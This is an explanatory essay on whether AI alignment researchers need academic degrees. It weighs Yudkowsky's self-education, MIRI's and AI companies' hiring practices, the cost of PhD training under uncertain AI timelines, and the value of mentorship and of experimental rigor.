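# Do AI alignment researchers need degrees? Self-taught researchers and the case for academic training

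## Yudkowsky's self-education and MIRI's hiring rule

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, did not attend high school or college. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he founded, advertises research jobs in Berkeley, California, with no degree requirement, which is unusual in the sciences. Anyone who wants to enter the field, hire for it or fund it has a stake in whether alignment researchers need academic training.

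The claim that alignment researchers don't need degrees can mean three things. It can mean that they don't need even a bachelor's, or only that they don't need a PhD, though they may still need three or four years of university mathematics. It can also mean that they don't need supervised training, in which someone more experienced sets them problems, reads their drafts and catches their mistakes. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A researcher may have worked for years beside a mentor without getting a degree, or have a physics degree and have learned alignment alone. Yudkowsky's career bears on all three claims, while MIRI's hiring record bears mostly on the one about PhDs.

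### How Yudkowsky taught himself

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, when he was about 20, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Brian and Sabine Atkins funded it. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky later came to think that future AI systems could endanger humanity, and MIRI (2024) dates its turn to the alignment problem to around 2003. The institute took its present name in 2013.

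In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan finds "the arrogance of the autodidact" (a self-taught person) in Yudkowsky's writing and counts it as part of his charm. Yudkowsky's own account, in the late-2000s essay *My Best and Worst Mistake*, is less flattering. He recalls that he had written off academic AI as a "sick, dead field" because it had promised so much and delivered so little. He looked for answers elsewhere, reading cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology, along with more than one branch of AI.

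Yudkowsky thinks this helped him. Someone who has studied the brain expects the parts of a mind to resemble the visual cortex or the cerebellum, while someone who has read only AI books may make what he considers a common mistake and expect a module for common sense. He also believed that intelligence had no simple explanation, so he kept reading after his first clever ideas instead of rushing to build them.

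Teaching himself also had large drawbacks. By his account, he read too few AI books, and the wrong ones. He decided that there could be no mathematics of intelligence, and he did not look hard enough to find the good mathematics that already existed. He refused to define "intelligence" because he thought other people's definitions had misled them, and he later saw that this had allowed sloppy reasoning. He now says he was wrong to treat the academic field as a "desolate wasteland." A degree course would probably have caught some of these errors, since it assigns the standard textbooks and its examiners ask for definitions.

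Yudkowsky warns against treating his path as a model for others. He describes several of his successes as semi-accidental, since he took the right steps for the wrong reasons, and notes that readers would probably never have heard of him if he had run into a true dead end. Because of this selection effect, his career shows that a person without schooling can help found a research field, but not how many people tried the same thing and failed.

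### The mathematics he missed

Yudkowsky worried most about the gap in his mathematics. In *The Level Above Mine*, another essay of the same period, he compares himself with E. T. Jaynes, who wrote a celebrated book on probability theory, and says that he has mastered no subject as Jaynes had mastered that one. He considers several possible explanations, including that he may lack the talent, or that he may have spent too much of his youth gathering resources to support his work and pursuing ideas with little mathematics in them, when he could have studied mathematics full-time. He calls that choice irrevocable and imagines that at 40 he might be unable to get any further and could only hand his resources to someone younger. He is describing a fear, and he offers no evidence that people who learn mathematics late can't master it.

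When a reader objected that mathematical talent has little to do with achievement outside mathematics, Yudkowsky replied that the next problems he had to solve would need more of it than he had used so far. One of these problems, which requires a good command of logic, is how an AI system that rewrites its own code can verify that the new version will keep the same goals. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to the obvious approach, in which the system trusts whatever its successor proves. By this theorem, if a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true," then it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that sentence for every P, because it would then prove every P, including the false ones. So an AI system that relies on such a proof system seems to have no grounds for trusting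 a successor that relies on the same one.

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said he wanted to study mathematics out of "a sense of inadequacy." He called himself a "spoiled math prodigy" and said that, by a real mathematician's standard, he knew practically no advanced mathematics. He planned to spend at least a year catching up. He compared himself with Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who worked with him in the summers and had trained for mathematics competitions. Herreshoff once proved in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to training. As a child he had been so far ahead of his age group that he could get by on seeing the answer, so he never practiced on mathematics that was not obvious to him. Competitions had forced Herreshoff to do so. The story suggests the value of hard practice against strong rivals, which a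 university can provide but which Herreshoff had also found outside one.

Yudkowsky credited himself with good taste in results. Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which questions and ideas are worth pursuing, and he guessed that 95% of the difficulty in his problems lay in finding the right theorem to prove. He said he sometimes looked at the last line of a long derivation by Herreshoff and declared it wrong, and that he was right perhaps half the time. If most of Herreshoff's derivations were sound, that hit rate is useful because it helps a colleague decide what to recheck. But the figure is Yudkowsky's own rough recollection, and it reflects well on him. He also doubted that taste would be enough. He suspected that he would have to get better at proving theorems to know which ones to prove, and if that is right, a researcher with good taste still needs technical training.

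### What MIRI has asked of applicants

Around 2002 the institute published a forbidding recruiting page called *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, a seed AI being one that can improve itself. One reader later took its message to be that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and the page discouraged some readers from offering any help. Yudkowsky replied that the bar applied only to the team that would build the final system, and that the page needed updating. He added that people who wrote to him would do well to mention something like the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. An Olympiad result is itself a credential, meaning a sign of ability that others can check without judging the work. An employer that looks at such results can ignore degrees partly because it has other evidence of ability.

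Calls from the following years, before the Singularity Institute changed its name, were more inviting. In one, the institute sought volunteers and interns with any one of several traits, such as a history of publishing academic papers or dazzling brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, so applicants didn't need an academic record. In an advertisement for remote editors, it went further and called age and credentials "irrelevant." The job was polishing second drafts, starting at $14 an hour. An employer can judge an edited draft by reading it, but a research proposal is much harder to judge.

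From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, a mathematical research program on how a highly reliable reasoning system could work. In the mid-2010s Malo Bourgon, then an analyst at the institute and now its chief executive, described its hiring criteria. MIRI wanted people with a strong talent for mathematics or another quantitative subject and an interest in the problems it worked on. Further academic study would help, because it teaches more mathematics, but it was not necessary.

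MIRI could hire people without degrees because its hiring process let it see their work first. Applicants usually began by working on one of its published problems, alone or in a local study group. They then usually had to attend a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the researchers got to know them. If that went well, they could work part-time as contractors, and some of them moved on to full-time jobs. This amounted to a very long work test, which gave MIRI better evidence of what applicants could do than a diploma would have. It also took a lot of researchers' time for each person hired, and gave newcomers a good deal of contact with experienced people.

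MIRI's hiring rule was broadest in 2018, when it was recruiting people to help carry out a research program that others had conceived. In that year's research update, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that applicants needed no PhD, background in machine learning or previous research experience, but did need to program at the level of Google's best engineers. MIRI had just started a set of software-based projects. Soares explained that good engineers could speed up this work, so MIRI could relax its earlier demand for an extremely close fit in research taste. The ideas behind the projects came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein.

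It is hard for outsiders to judge how well those hires did. In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. He accepted that this would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. The policy also prevents outsiders from comparing the work of staff who had research training with that of staff who had none.

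By its own account, MIRI moved toward communication and AI governance in the summer of 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it explained that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Later that year, a member of its communications team replied to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before."

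MIRI's current advertisements are weak evidence about what alignment research jobs require, because most of them are for other kinds of work. People quote MIRI's statement that there are "no formal degree requirements to work on the team," which comes from its September 2025 posting for a *Technical Governance Researcher*. That team studies regulation, international coordination and the weaknesses of existing safety policies. MIRI is especially keen on applicants with a strong background in AI safety who also know about AI chips, have worked in policy or have already produced good safety research. The same sentence on degrees appears in MIRI's postings for a *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* and a policy advisor. MIRI also planned to hire between two and eight people in communications for 2026, including writers and a social media manager, and its notice does not mention degrees.

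### Which degrees MIRI's researchers held

MIRI's hiring rule does not require a degree, but any number of the people hired under it could have had one. MIRI's *Our Team* page gives the backgrounds of several, but not all, of the researchers from the institute's main period of alignment work, between 2013 and 2020.

| Researcher | Formal study | Work at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No high school or college | Co-founder; helped shape the research agenda |
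| Nate Soares | None listed; formerly a software engineer at Google | Main author of most of the Agent Foundations agenda |
| Benya Fallenstein | Bachelor's in mathematics, Vienna | Logical uncertainty, self-reference, safe goals |
| Scott Garrabrant | PhD in mathematics, UCLA | Main author of "Logical Induction" (2016) |
| Sam Eisenstat | Studied pure mathematics, Waterloo | Logical uncertainty and decision theory |
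| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | BSc in mathematics, Chicago; on leave from a PhD program in logic, Berkeley | Foundations of rational agency |
| Abram Demski | Completing a PhD in computer science, Southern California | Gaps in formal theories of rationality |

Five of the seven had studied mathematics or computer science at university, and three of them had a PhD or had started one. The entry for Soares is missing, but he may still have a degree. Herreshoff, the colleague with the 30-second proof, had been at Stanford. MIRI hired him and Eisenstat from Google (MIRI, 2017). Among the outside research associates, Stuart Armstrong has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford, and Vanessa Kosoy has a bachelor's degree from Tel Aviv.

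This record supports fairly well the claim that no PhD is needed. Fallenstein, who has a bachelor's degree, started the line of work that grew into the 2018 projects. There is little evidence that no degree at all is needed, because Yudkowsky is the only person on the list who certainly has none, and he founded the institute rather than being hired by it. The main author of the best-known theorem-proving paper in the table is a mathematician with a PhD. That may reflect who enjoys this kind of mathematics more than what a doctorate adds, but MIRI clearly drew on university training even where it did not ask for it.

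MIRI's later governance researchers fit the same pattern. The four people MIRI lists, three current team members and the former lead, all have at least a bachelor's degree, in subjects from psychology to physics. MIRI mentions no doctorate for any of them. All four also took part in MATS, a fellowship of about three months that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. On the team's *Careers* page, MIRI encourages early-career researchers to apply to work with its staff through MATS and similar mentored programs.

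## The case that alignment researchers do not need degrees

MIRI could hire people without degrees because it could watch applicants work first. Those who think the whole field could manage without degrees argue more broadly that universities reward work on the wrong problems, that students can learn the useful material without graduating, and that AI may advance too fast to leave time for a doctorate. They can also point to good researchers who never got one.

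### What academia rewards

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that academic careers steer people away from important problems. He cited Richard Hamming, who used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Yudkowsky answered that important problems don't offer an 80% chance of another publication in the next three months. He thought most people discard options like that before comparing them with others. Important problems are also often confusing, and a researcher who takes one on may look confused too. In Silicon Valley, by contrast, a founder whose company fails still gets plenty of respect.

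Yudkowsky was drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks academia mainly produces prestige. *Academia's Function* (2009) sets out his evidence. Students prefer professors who do research, though they know little about the research and get less attention because of it. Funders give more weight to the prestige of the researcher and institution than to how much the research could benefit the world. Journals, which largely decide who has prestige, judge work more by its difficulty and use of standard methods than by its usefulness or depth. If Hanson is right, academia is a bad place for a young researcher with an important question and no standard method for answering it.

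The statistician Andrew Gelman called Hanson's view extreme and said it didn't fit the academia he knew. In return for their money, he said, his customers learn to fit multilevel models, a statistical technique. Hanson himself lists teaching and adding to knowledge among academia's functions in *More Academic Prestige Futures*, alongside conferring prestige. His theory mostly concerns why people pay for academia, so even if it is entirely correct, a mathematics course could still teach mathematics.

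Yudkowsky makes a similar point about undergraduate degrees. When Horgan asked him whether college was overrated, he saw no reason to doubt the economists who think it has mostly become a positional good, meaning something whose value lies in having more of it than other people. That may be a reason for a society to spend less on college, but it is a weaker reason for an applicant to skip it, since they still compete with people who have degrees.

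Baez agreed that the quest for prestige does harm, but replied that tenure, a permanent academic post, offers "immense opportunities for risky and exciting pursuits" to anyone brave enough to use it. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), which compares what professors work on before and after they get tenure, provides some evidence for this. About two-thirds take up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third drop one. Their work also tends to become more novel by the standards of science as a whole. But professors almost never change direction completely, and the comparison can't easily separate the effect of tenure from that of experience.

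Tenure also comes too late to help someone who is deciding whether to start a PhD. A student typically gets three to five years of funding. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, whose essay recommends PhDs to people who want to lead AI safety research, think this is enough time to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas under a hands-off advisor. But they add that many students waste it on low-risk, incremental work, as Yudkowsky would predict.

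Researchers outside universities still have to persuade funders to support them. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) describes working with little academic bureaucracy. He set his own research agenda, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and spent about a day on each grant application. He recommended the Long-Term Future Fund above other funders. He summarized one fund manager's view that successful applicants usually have at least one of three things: an application that clearly shows they understand the alignment problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online writing that shows the same understanding. He expected most newcomers to rely on their writing.

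This system is much more open to people without degrees than an academic job search, but they depend on the opinions of a small group. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a 50-year-old independent researcher warned newcomers that good new ideas may not attract much interest on the forum where most of this writing appears.

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky doubts the advice to get a PhD so that others will listen. He thinks most people reject his ideas about AI because they sound like science fiction, and only then look for a reason and notice that he has no PhD. He expects that if he had one, they would tell him to come back with tenure. His example is Eric Drexler, who got the same advice about his vision of nanotechnology. Drexler spent six years writing up the technical details and earned a PhD for it, but as far as Yudkowsky knows, the critics did not change their minds.

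A commenter called Robin, evidently Hanson, replied that people can have several objections at once, and that a PhD can be one piece of relevant evidence. He also advised Yudkowsky to care less about average listeners than about experts who could build on his work. That seems right for a researcher, because most of the people who decide whether to use a result are other researchers.

### Learning the material without finishing the degree

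Wentworth wrote his guide for people who already have the technical skills, which he thinks probably means a graduate-level education. But he calls a PhD "definitely not a formal requirement" and knows a few people who think less than a full undergraduate education can be enough. He never went to graduate school, although he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD program. His career is therefore evidence only that a researcher can do without a PhD, since he did go to university.

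His main argument is that alignment has no agreed framework yet, so nobody knows which background knowledge will matter. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Few degree programs cover that mix, and someone who has read widely may find a useful combination that specialists have missed.

A seventh-year PhD student commenting on Wentworth's post saw a problem with using a doctorate to get this kind of breadth, because PhD programs often start fairly broad and then narrow until the student is learning things useful only for the thesis. The student advised others to treat the first couple of years as preparation, spend the rest on alignment research, and decide along the way whether to finish. Another participant strongly agreed, and joked that dropping out of a PhD is "one of the most widely-recognized credentials" in the field. A dropout has the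 graduate-level background and has also shown initiative. But getting into a PhD program usually takes a bachelor's degree, so while this is encouraging for people who want to leave a doctorate early, it doesn't help those who never went to university.

Chris Olah, a prominent AI researcher who has no degree, thinks that reaching research level takes longer than it needs to. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he blames "research debt", his term for poor explanations, bad notation and ideas that nobody has properly digested. When someone fixes these problems, outsiders can reach the frontier sooner. However, his example of a field that takes years to learn is mathematics, which is mainly what MIRI's Agent Foundations program required.

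One critic of Wentworth's post wanted alignment to become an ordinary academic field, with concrete technical problems and ways to measure progress. The critic thought that people who work alone may take longer to produce anything good, because intuitions develop slowly and "supervision makes everything so much easier." The critic suggested finding a good supervisor from outside AI safety who was happy for the student to work on it. This is an objection to the claim that researchers need no supervised training, not to the much weaker argument about finishing degrees.

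### What five years of training cost

The argument that a degree takes too long depends on when transformative AI arrives, that is, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Gleave and colleagues estimate that it typically takes around five years to become a research lead, someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. They accept that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but point out that if it is ten years away, a new research lead still has about five years to contribute. A commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean nine years or one, so people who expect transformative AI in that period should probably start research immediately.

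Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of T years. The chance that it has not arrived after five years is then 2^(-5/T). Because the yearly chance is constant, someone who finishes training before it arrives can expect as much working time as someone who starts work today. Five years of training with no useful output therefore reduce a researcher's expected working time to 2^(-5/T) of what it would be without training. To break even, the trained researcher must produce 2^(5/T) times as much per year as an untrained one.

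| Median wait (T) | Expected working time left | Break-even output, no useful work during training | Break-even output, half the normal output during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.41 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

Reducing T from ten years to three more than doubles the improvement that training has to produce.

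One participant replied to the commenter that research quality varies enormously, so a PhD might plausibly triple it. If it did, training would be worthwhile whenever the median wait was longer than about 3.2 years, even if the student produced nothing useful during the PhD. But the tripling is a guess, and the calculation assumes that an untrained researcher never improves, when people also learn on the job. Another participant thought that five years as a research engineer teach research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. For anyone who can get such a job, the benefit of a PhD is only the skill it adds beyond what the job would teach.

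Students can also do safety research during the PhD, as in the table's last column. A commenter gave Stephen Casper as an example, and *Looking back on my alignment PhD* is a frank account of four years spent this way, beginning with the mistakes. Other students have much less freedom. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a PhD student in computer vision complained of spending a summer building software for a group of sociologists. The student's advisor expected new students to spend about 80% of their time on general work for the lab. How much useful research a student can do depends heavily on the advisor and the topic.

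The commenter who worried about early arrival was right that the date is uncertain, but uncertainty alone makes training look better. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in ten years, five years of training would use up half the working time, and yearly output would have to double to compensate. If AI instead had the same chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of ten years, training would leave 61% of the expected working time, and yearly output would have to be only 1.65 times as high. AI might take 20 or 30 years, and the long careers in those cases more than make up for the cases where it arrives before training ends. The commenter's advice still makes sense for people who think research done in the next few years is worth much more than later research.

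### Degree requirements at AI companies

Before 2025, several people with some knowledge of the leading AI companies described on forums how the companies hired. One of them, in a discussion of the essay by Gleave and colleagues, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs. These recruits often had an undergraduate degree, sometimes a master's, and rarely no degree at all. They typically had some experience of research, engineering or machine learning, and the participant thought they got at least some research mentorship after joining. The companies could hire people without doctorates partly because they provided some of the training themselves.

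DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguished more sharply between research engineers and research scientists. Participants thought it had never required a PhD for engineers but had generally expected one from scientists. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike, then at DeepMind, said its safety team would love to hire more people with "a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience."

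In another forum exchange, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described the formal requirement for scientists in similar terms. He disagreed with others who thought that DeepMind gave its engineers less freedom than OpenAI, which did not officially separate engineers from scientists, and he could name two engineers who were leading safety projects. He thought most project leaders had PhDs because people with PhDs were usually better at leading research, and he expected the same pattern at companies with a single job title. If he is right, dropping the requirement lets more people apply but doesn't greatly change who leads projects.

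Self-taught applicants also had to get an interview. Shah explained that DeepMind had too many applicants to interview them all, so candidates needed some sign that they were worth the time. That sign could be a recommendation from him or good public work, such as a post by Matthew Rahtz that Shah thought was easily enough to earn an interview. Andy Jones of Anthropic similarly suggested testing engineers by whether they could write a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library.

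All of this comes from a few people describing what they had seen, and some of them disagreed. Requirements also vary by role and change over time, so anyone applying in late 2026 should go by the current job posting.

### Careers without a degree

Olah left university early in his studies to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects instead of studying. He later spent four years at Google Brain, then led OpenAI's interpretability team, which studied what happens inside neural networks. He left OpenAI to help start an AI company focused on large models and safety. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known early paper in the field.

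Olah had no degree, but his fellowship served as a credential. He told 80,000 Hours that the approval that came with it was worth more to him than the money, because adults who had not supported his plans "totally came around." He also values close contact with experienced researchers. To develop research taste, he suggests listing possible problems and having a mentor rate each from one to ten, which is much faster than finishing a project to find out whether it was worth doing. For technique, he recommends programming side by side with people who are good at it.

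Neel Nanda was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind at 26 without a PhD, according to notes on another 80,000 Hours interview, *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26*. In the discussion of the essay by Gleave and colleagues, an OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree said they had taught themselves machine learning and published papers without much mentorship before joining the company. At OpenAI, their manager mentored them directly, and they sought advice from many colleagues. The researcher called their case "quite unusual" and warned others against generalizing from it.

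That warning is about survivorship bias, the selection effect that Yudkowsky noticed in his own career. Suppose five people without degrees have become well-known alignment researchers. Their success rate would be one in two if ten people tried, but only one in 200 if a thousand did. The five careers would look the same in either case, and most of the people who gave up would never have given an interview about it. A 19-year-old therefore can't judge from careers like Olah's how likely the same choice is to work.

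Olah himself thinks that almost everyone who emails him to ask whether to go to university should go. He says that working without outside pressure takes a lot of self-discipline, which many people lack. He suggests that people are likely to do well with a year or more outside university if they can support themselves and have already completed a large project purely because they wanted to. Some of the Thiel fellows he saw thrive had finished an undergraduate degree before they turned 20.

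People who leave also need something to go to. In the discussion of *Dropping out isn't a plan*, one commenter supported people who quit to join an alignment organization that wanted them, but noticed that many who talked about dropping out had no good plan for what to do next. Another thought that some people can only work out what they want after they leave. Starting in the evenings is a less risky way to find out, with or without a degree. One independent researcher wrote under Wentworth's post that he had taken up alignment as a hobby while working a normal industry job. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about better ones for about a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned him down. He kept his job until another funder offered him a grant a few months later.

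## The case for academic training: rigor, legibility and mentorship

A researcher who works alone may spend months on a bad idea before finding out. Adam Gleave, who runs the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI and has a PhD from Berkeley, thinks a good PhD program greatly shortens that time. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which he wrote with Ortega and McGowan, recommends a doctorate for future research leads but not for most people in the field. Someone who wants to run experiments others have designed will learn faster as a research engineer on a great team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, project management or operations.

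Gleave relies partly on the track record of people with PhDs. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, although some people become leads by working their way up as contributors. This doesn't show that the PhD made them good researchers. Applicants to a top-20 machine learning program probably need a couple of research papers before they start, so these programs select people who are already promising. A graduate student raises the same doubt in *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* and adds that some employers insisted on the degree. To show that a PhD itself helps, Gleave needs to explain what students learn during one that they would not learn elsewhere.

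### How a mentor speeds up learning

In Gleave's account, a student proposes an idea that could easily take six months to test. An experienced mentor should quickly have a sense of how promising it is and can explain why. The student drops the idea or improves it, and brings another one the next week. With practice, the student learns to predict what the mentor will say, and then what other professors and senior students would. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the mentor, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

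Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind team leader, described the same problem to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He compared a new researcher to a neural network that needs a lot of good training data. Programmers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but researchers can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea, so research taste develops slowly.

In the time a five-year PhD takes, a researcher who works alone and needs six months to judge each idea can judge about 10. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. If a mentor judged one idea at each meeting, the researcher would get feedback on about 130 ideas in that time, or about 250 with weekly meetings, allowing for some missed weeks.

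A mentor's verdict is only an opinion, though, and expert opinions can be poor. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed specialists in language processing 45 pairs of research ideas, some of them about alignment, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but the researchers chose those experts by their scores on the same questions, which inflates the figure.

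With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. They also had a harder task than most mentors, because they spent only about nine minutes on each pair and the ideas came from conference papers, which don't usually include obvious failures. A mentor who steers a beginner away from a dead end is probably more accurate.

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much better a mentor has to be. Suppose that half of all ideas work and that a finished experiment shows for certain whether an idea works, which gives the researcher one bit of information. A mentor who judges an idea correctly with probability q then provides 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per judgment.

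| How often the mentor is right | Value of 130 verdicts | Value of 250 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 experiments | 0 experiments |
| 60% | 4 experiments | 7 experiments |
| 70% | 15 experiments | 30 experiments |
| 80% | 36 experiments | 70 experiments |

If a student meets a mentor every other week and the mentor is right at least two-thirds of the time, the mentor's verdicts are worth more than ten finished experiments. Students also learn from running their own experiments, so even a less accurate mentor adds something, and the mentor's reasons may teach them more than the verdicts do. But the calculation assumes that the mentor's mistakes are independent of one another. A mentor who always underrates the same kind of idea will pass that bias on, which is a good reason to follow Gleave's advice and learn from several researchers.

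Software can now make some of these predictions. Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on past results, and it was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar accuracy, on a different set of ideas, for a model with only 8 billion parameters. Such models could help self-taught researchers a great deal. But when Wen and colleagues trained theirs to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to about 48%, so it was a poor substitute for a mentor who can explain a judgment.

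Fellowships also provide mentors. In the comments on the essay by Gleave and colleagues, one commenter doubted that mentors' time was as scarce as Gleave said, because many researchers seemed eager to give half an hour a week through programs like MATS. Another replied that a MATS mentorship lasts a limited time, while a PhD student has a supervisor for several years. Three months of weekly meetings provides only about 12 rounds of feedback. Some fellows keep their mentors for longer. Nanda takes on about eight fellows at a time and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week, but he told 80,000 Hours that he is bad at getting people to move on and had ended up with about 16. Other fellows lose their mentors when the program ends. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people who finish MATS without concrete plans apply to PhD programs.

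PhD students can't count on good mentoring either. Nanda thinks the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or have never learned to teach. A student who quit a German PhD in AI safety and wrote *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that students may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their area. A commenter on Gleave's essay, who has a PhD in a field related to psychology, guessed that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs. An hour every other week is only about 1.3% of a full-time job, so the guess is less damning than it sounds, but it does mean that a few missed meetings matter a lot.

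Companies can offer better managers, but Gleave thinks they often give new researchers too little practice in choosing what to work on, because senior staff set the agenda. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree and jokes that his best decision was "not wasting five years" on a PhD, largely agrees about this. He thinks a PhD is often a better place to learn to set new research agendas, because nobody can really stop a student from pursuing an odd idea.

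Nanda also thinks that students should leave a PhD when a better opportunity comes along, and he persuaded one student, Josh Engels, to leave a few years early and join his team. If he is right, most of the benefit comes from the training and little from the degree. But students who leave very early miss some of that training. Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two improving their technique, often on other people's ideas, before working mainly on their own ideas.

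### Baselines, seeds and confidence intervals

Gleave also thinks that a PhD teaches basic experimental habits even when the supervisor is mediocre. His examples are including a baseline, repeating the experiment with several random seeds, and reporting a confidence interval. A baseline is the score of an existing or simpler method, which shows readers how much the new method adds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, and changing it can change the result. A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

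Suppose a researcher develops a method meant to improve a language model's mathematics and tries it on a test of 30 questions. The model gets 11 right, or 37%. To interpret that score, the researcher needs a baseline, so they run the unmodified model, which gets 9 right, or 30%. The method now seems to add seven percentage points. The researcher then runs both versions ten times each with different seeds. The average is 32% with the method and 31% without it, and each version's scores have a standard deviation of five points across runs. The estimated gain is now one point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +6, so the method may have no effect.

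Some published results disappear in the same way. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. When they retested several published methods for improving a small model, the improved scores fell within the range the original model reached by chance. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows that comparing models on a single run each can reverse their ranking.

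Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, calculates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points required about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40. Checking the results against the variation between seeds invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

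Gleave says these precautions are "remarkably often missing" from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor. This is his impression, and he gives no count. Trained researchers omit them too. Hochlehnert and colleagues found weak evaluations in work from both universities and companies. The methods are not hard to learn from a textbook, but they are harder to apply to an exciting result of one's own when nobody will object if they are missing. A supervisor or reviewer often will object. Since Gleave treats close mentoring as an alternative to the PhD here, his observation supports supervised training more than it supports degrees.

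One commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs make people worse researchers. The commenter said these PhDs teach students bad methods of inference and teach them to write obscurely to sound smart, and sometimes give them an incentive to commit fraud. In the commenter's view, "almost any other job" would be better preparation for research than a PhD under a supervisor who trains students this way, if that were the only kind of supervisor available.

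Gleave agreed with much of this. He wrote that some labs put publishing above all else and ignore fraud, and that applicants should examine a supervisor's research and ask current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagreed about the alternative. He argued that students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, and said most of the people he had seen work under flawed supervisors turned out to be fine researchers. He admitted that he couldn't tell how they would have done otherwise, and that the admissions process might explain much of their success. His answer shows that a bad supervisor doesn't always ruin a student, but it doesn't show that the student gained more than they would have in a decent job.

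### How outsiders judge researchers

An expert may need days to check a research paper properly, while anyone can check a credential in minutes. A doctorate shows that a university examined someone's research and passed it. A peer-reviewed paper shows that a few specialists read the work and thought it good enough to publish. A known researcher who recommends an applicant puts some of their own reputation at risk, and Gleave notes that professors are well placed to write strong recommendation letters.

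People inside the field rely on degrees less, because they can read the work. Nanda calls a paper "a portable credential" that counts equally whether its author was at a prestigious university or working alone, if people take the time to see that it is good. A PhD from a well-known lab makes them more likely to do so. The former student in Germany thinks that machine learning and AI safety care little about credentials, but accepts that a PhD adds credibility in AI governance and is needed to become a professor.

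Alignment researchers also need to persuade people outside their field. A government official usually can't tell a sound experiment from a flawed one and has to rely on signs of expertise. Other AI scientists could judge the work but may never see it. Gleave argues that the pressure to publish teaches PhD students to write and defend conference papers, which helps them reach scientists who don't read LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research appears. This could also help convince those scientists that safety is important.

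Yudkowsky's reception shows what can happen without these signs. Horgan found the "arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing charming, but told him that the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon transform the world, was an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." The same reply works against anyone who rejects an argument because its author has no degree, but it doesn't help a reader who can't assess the argument and has to decide whom to trust.

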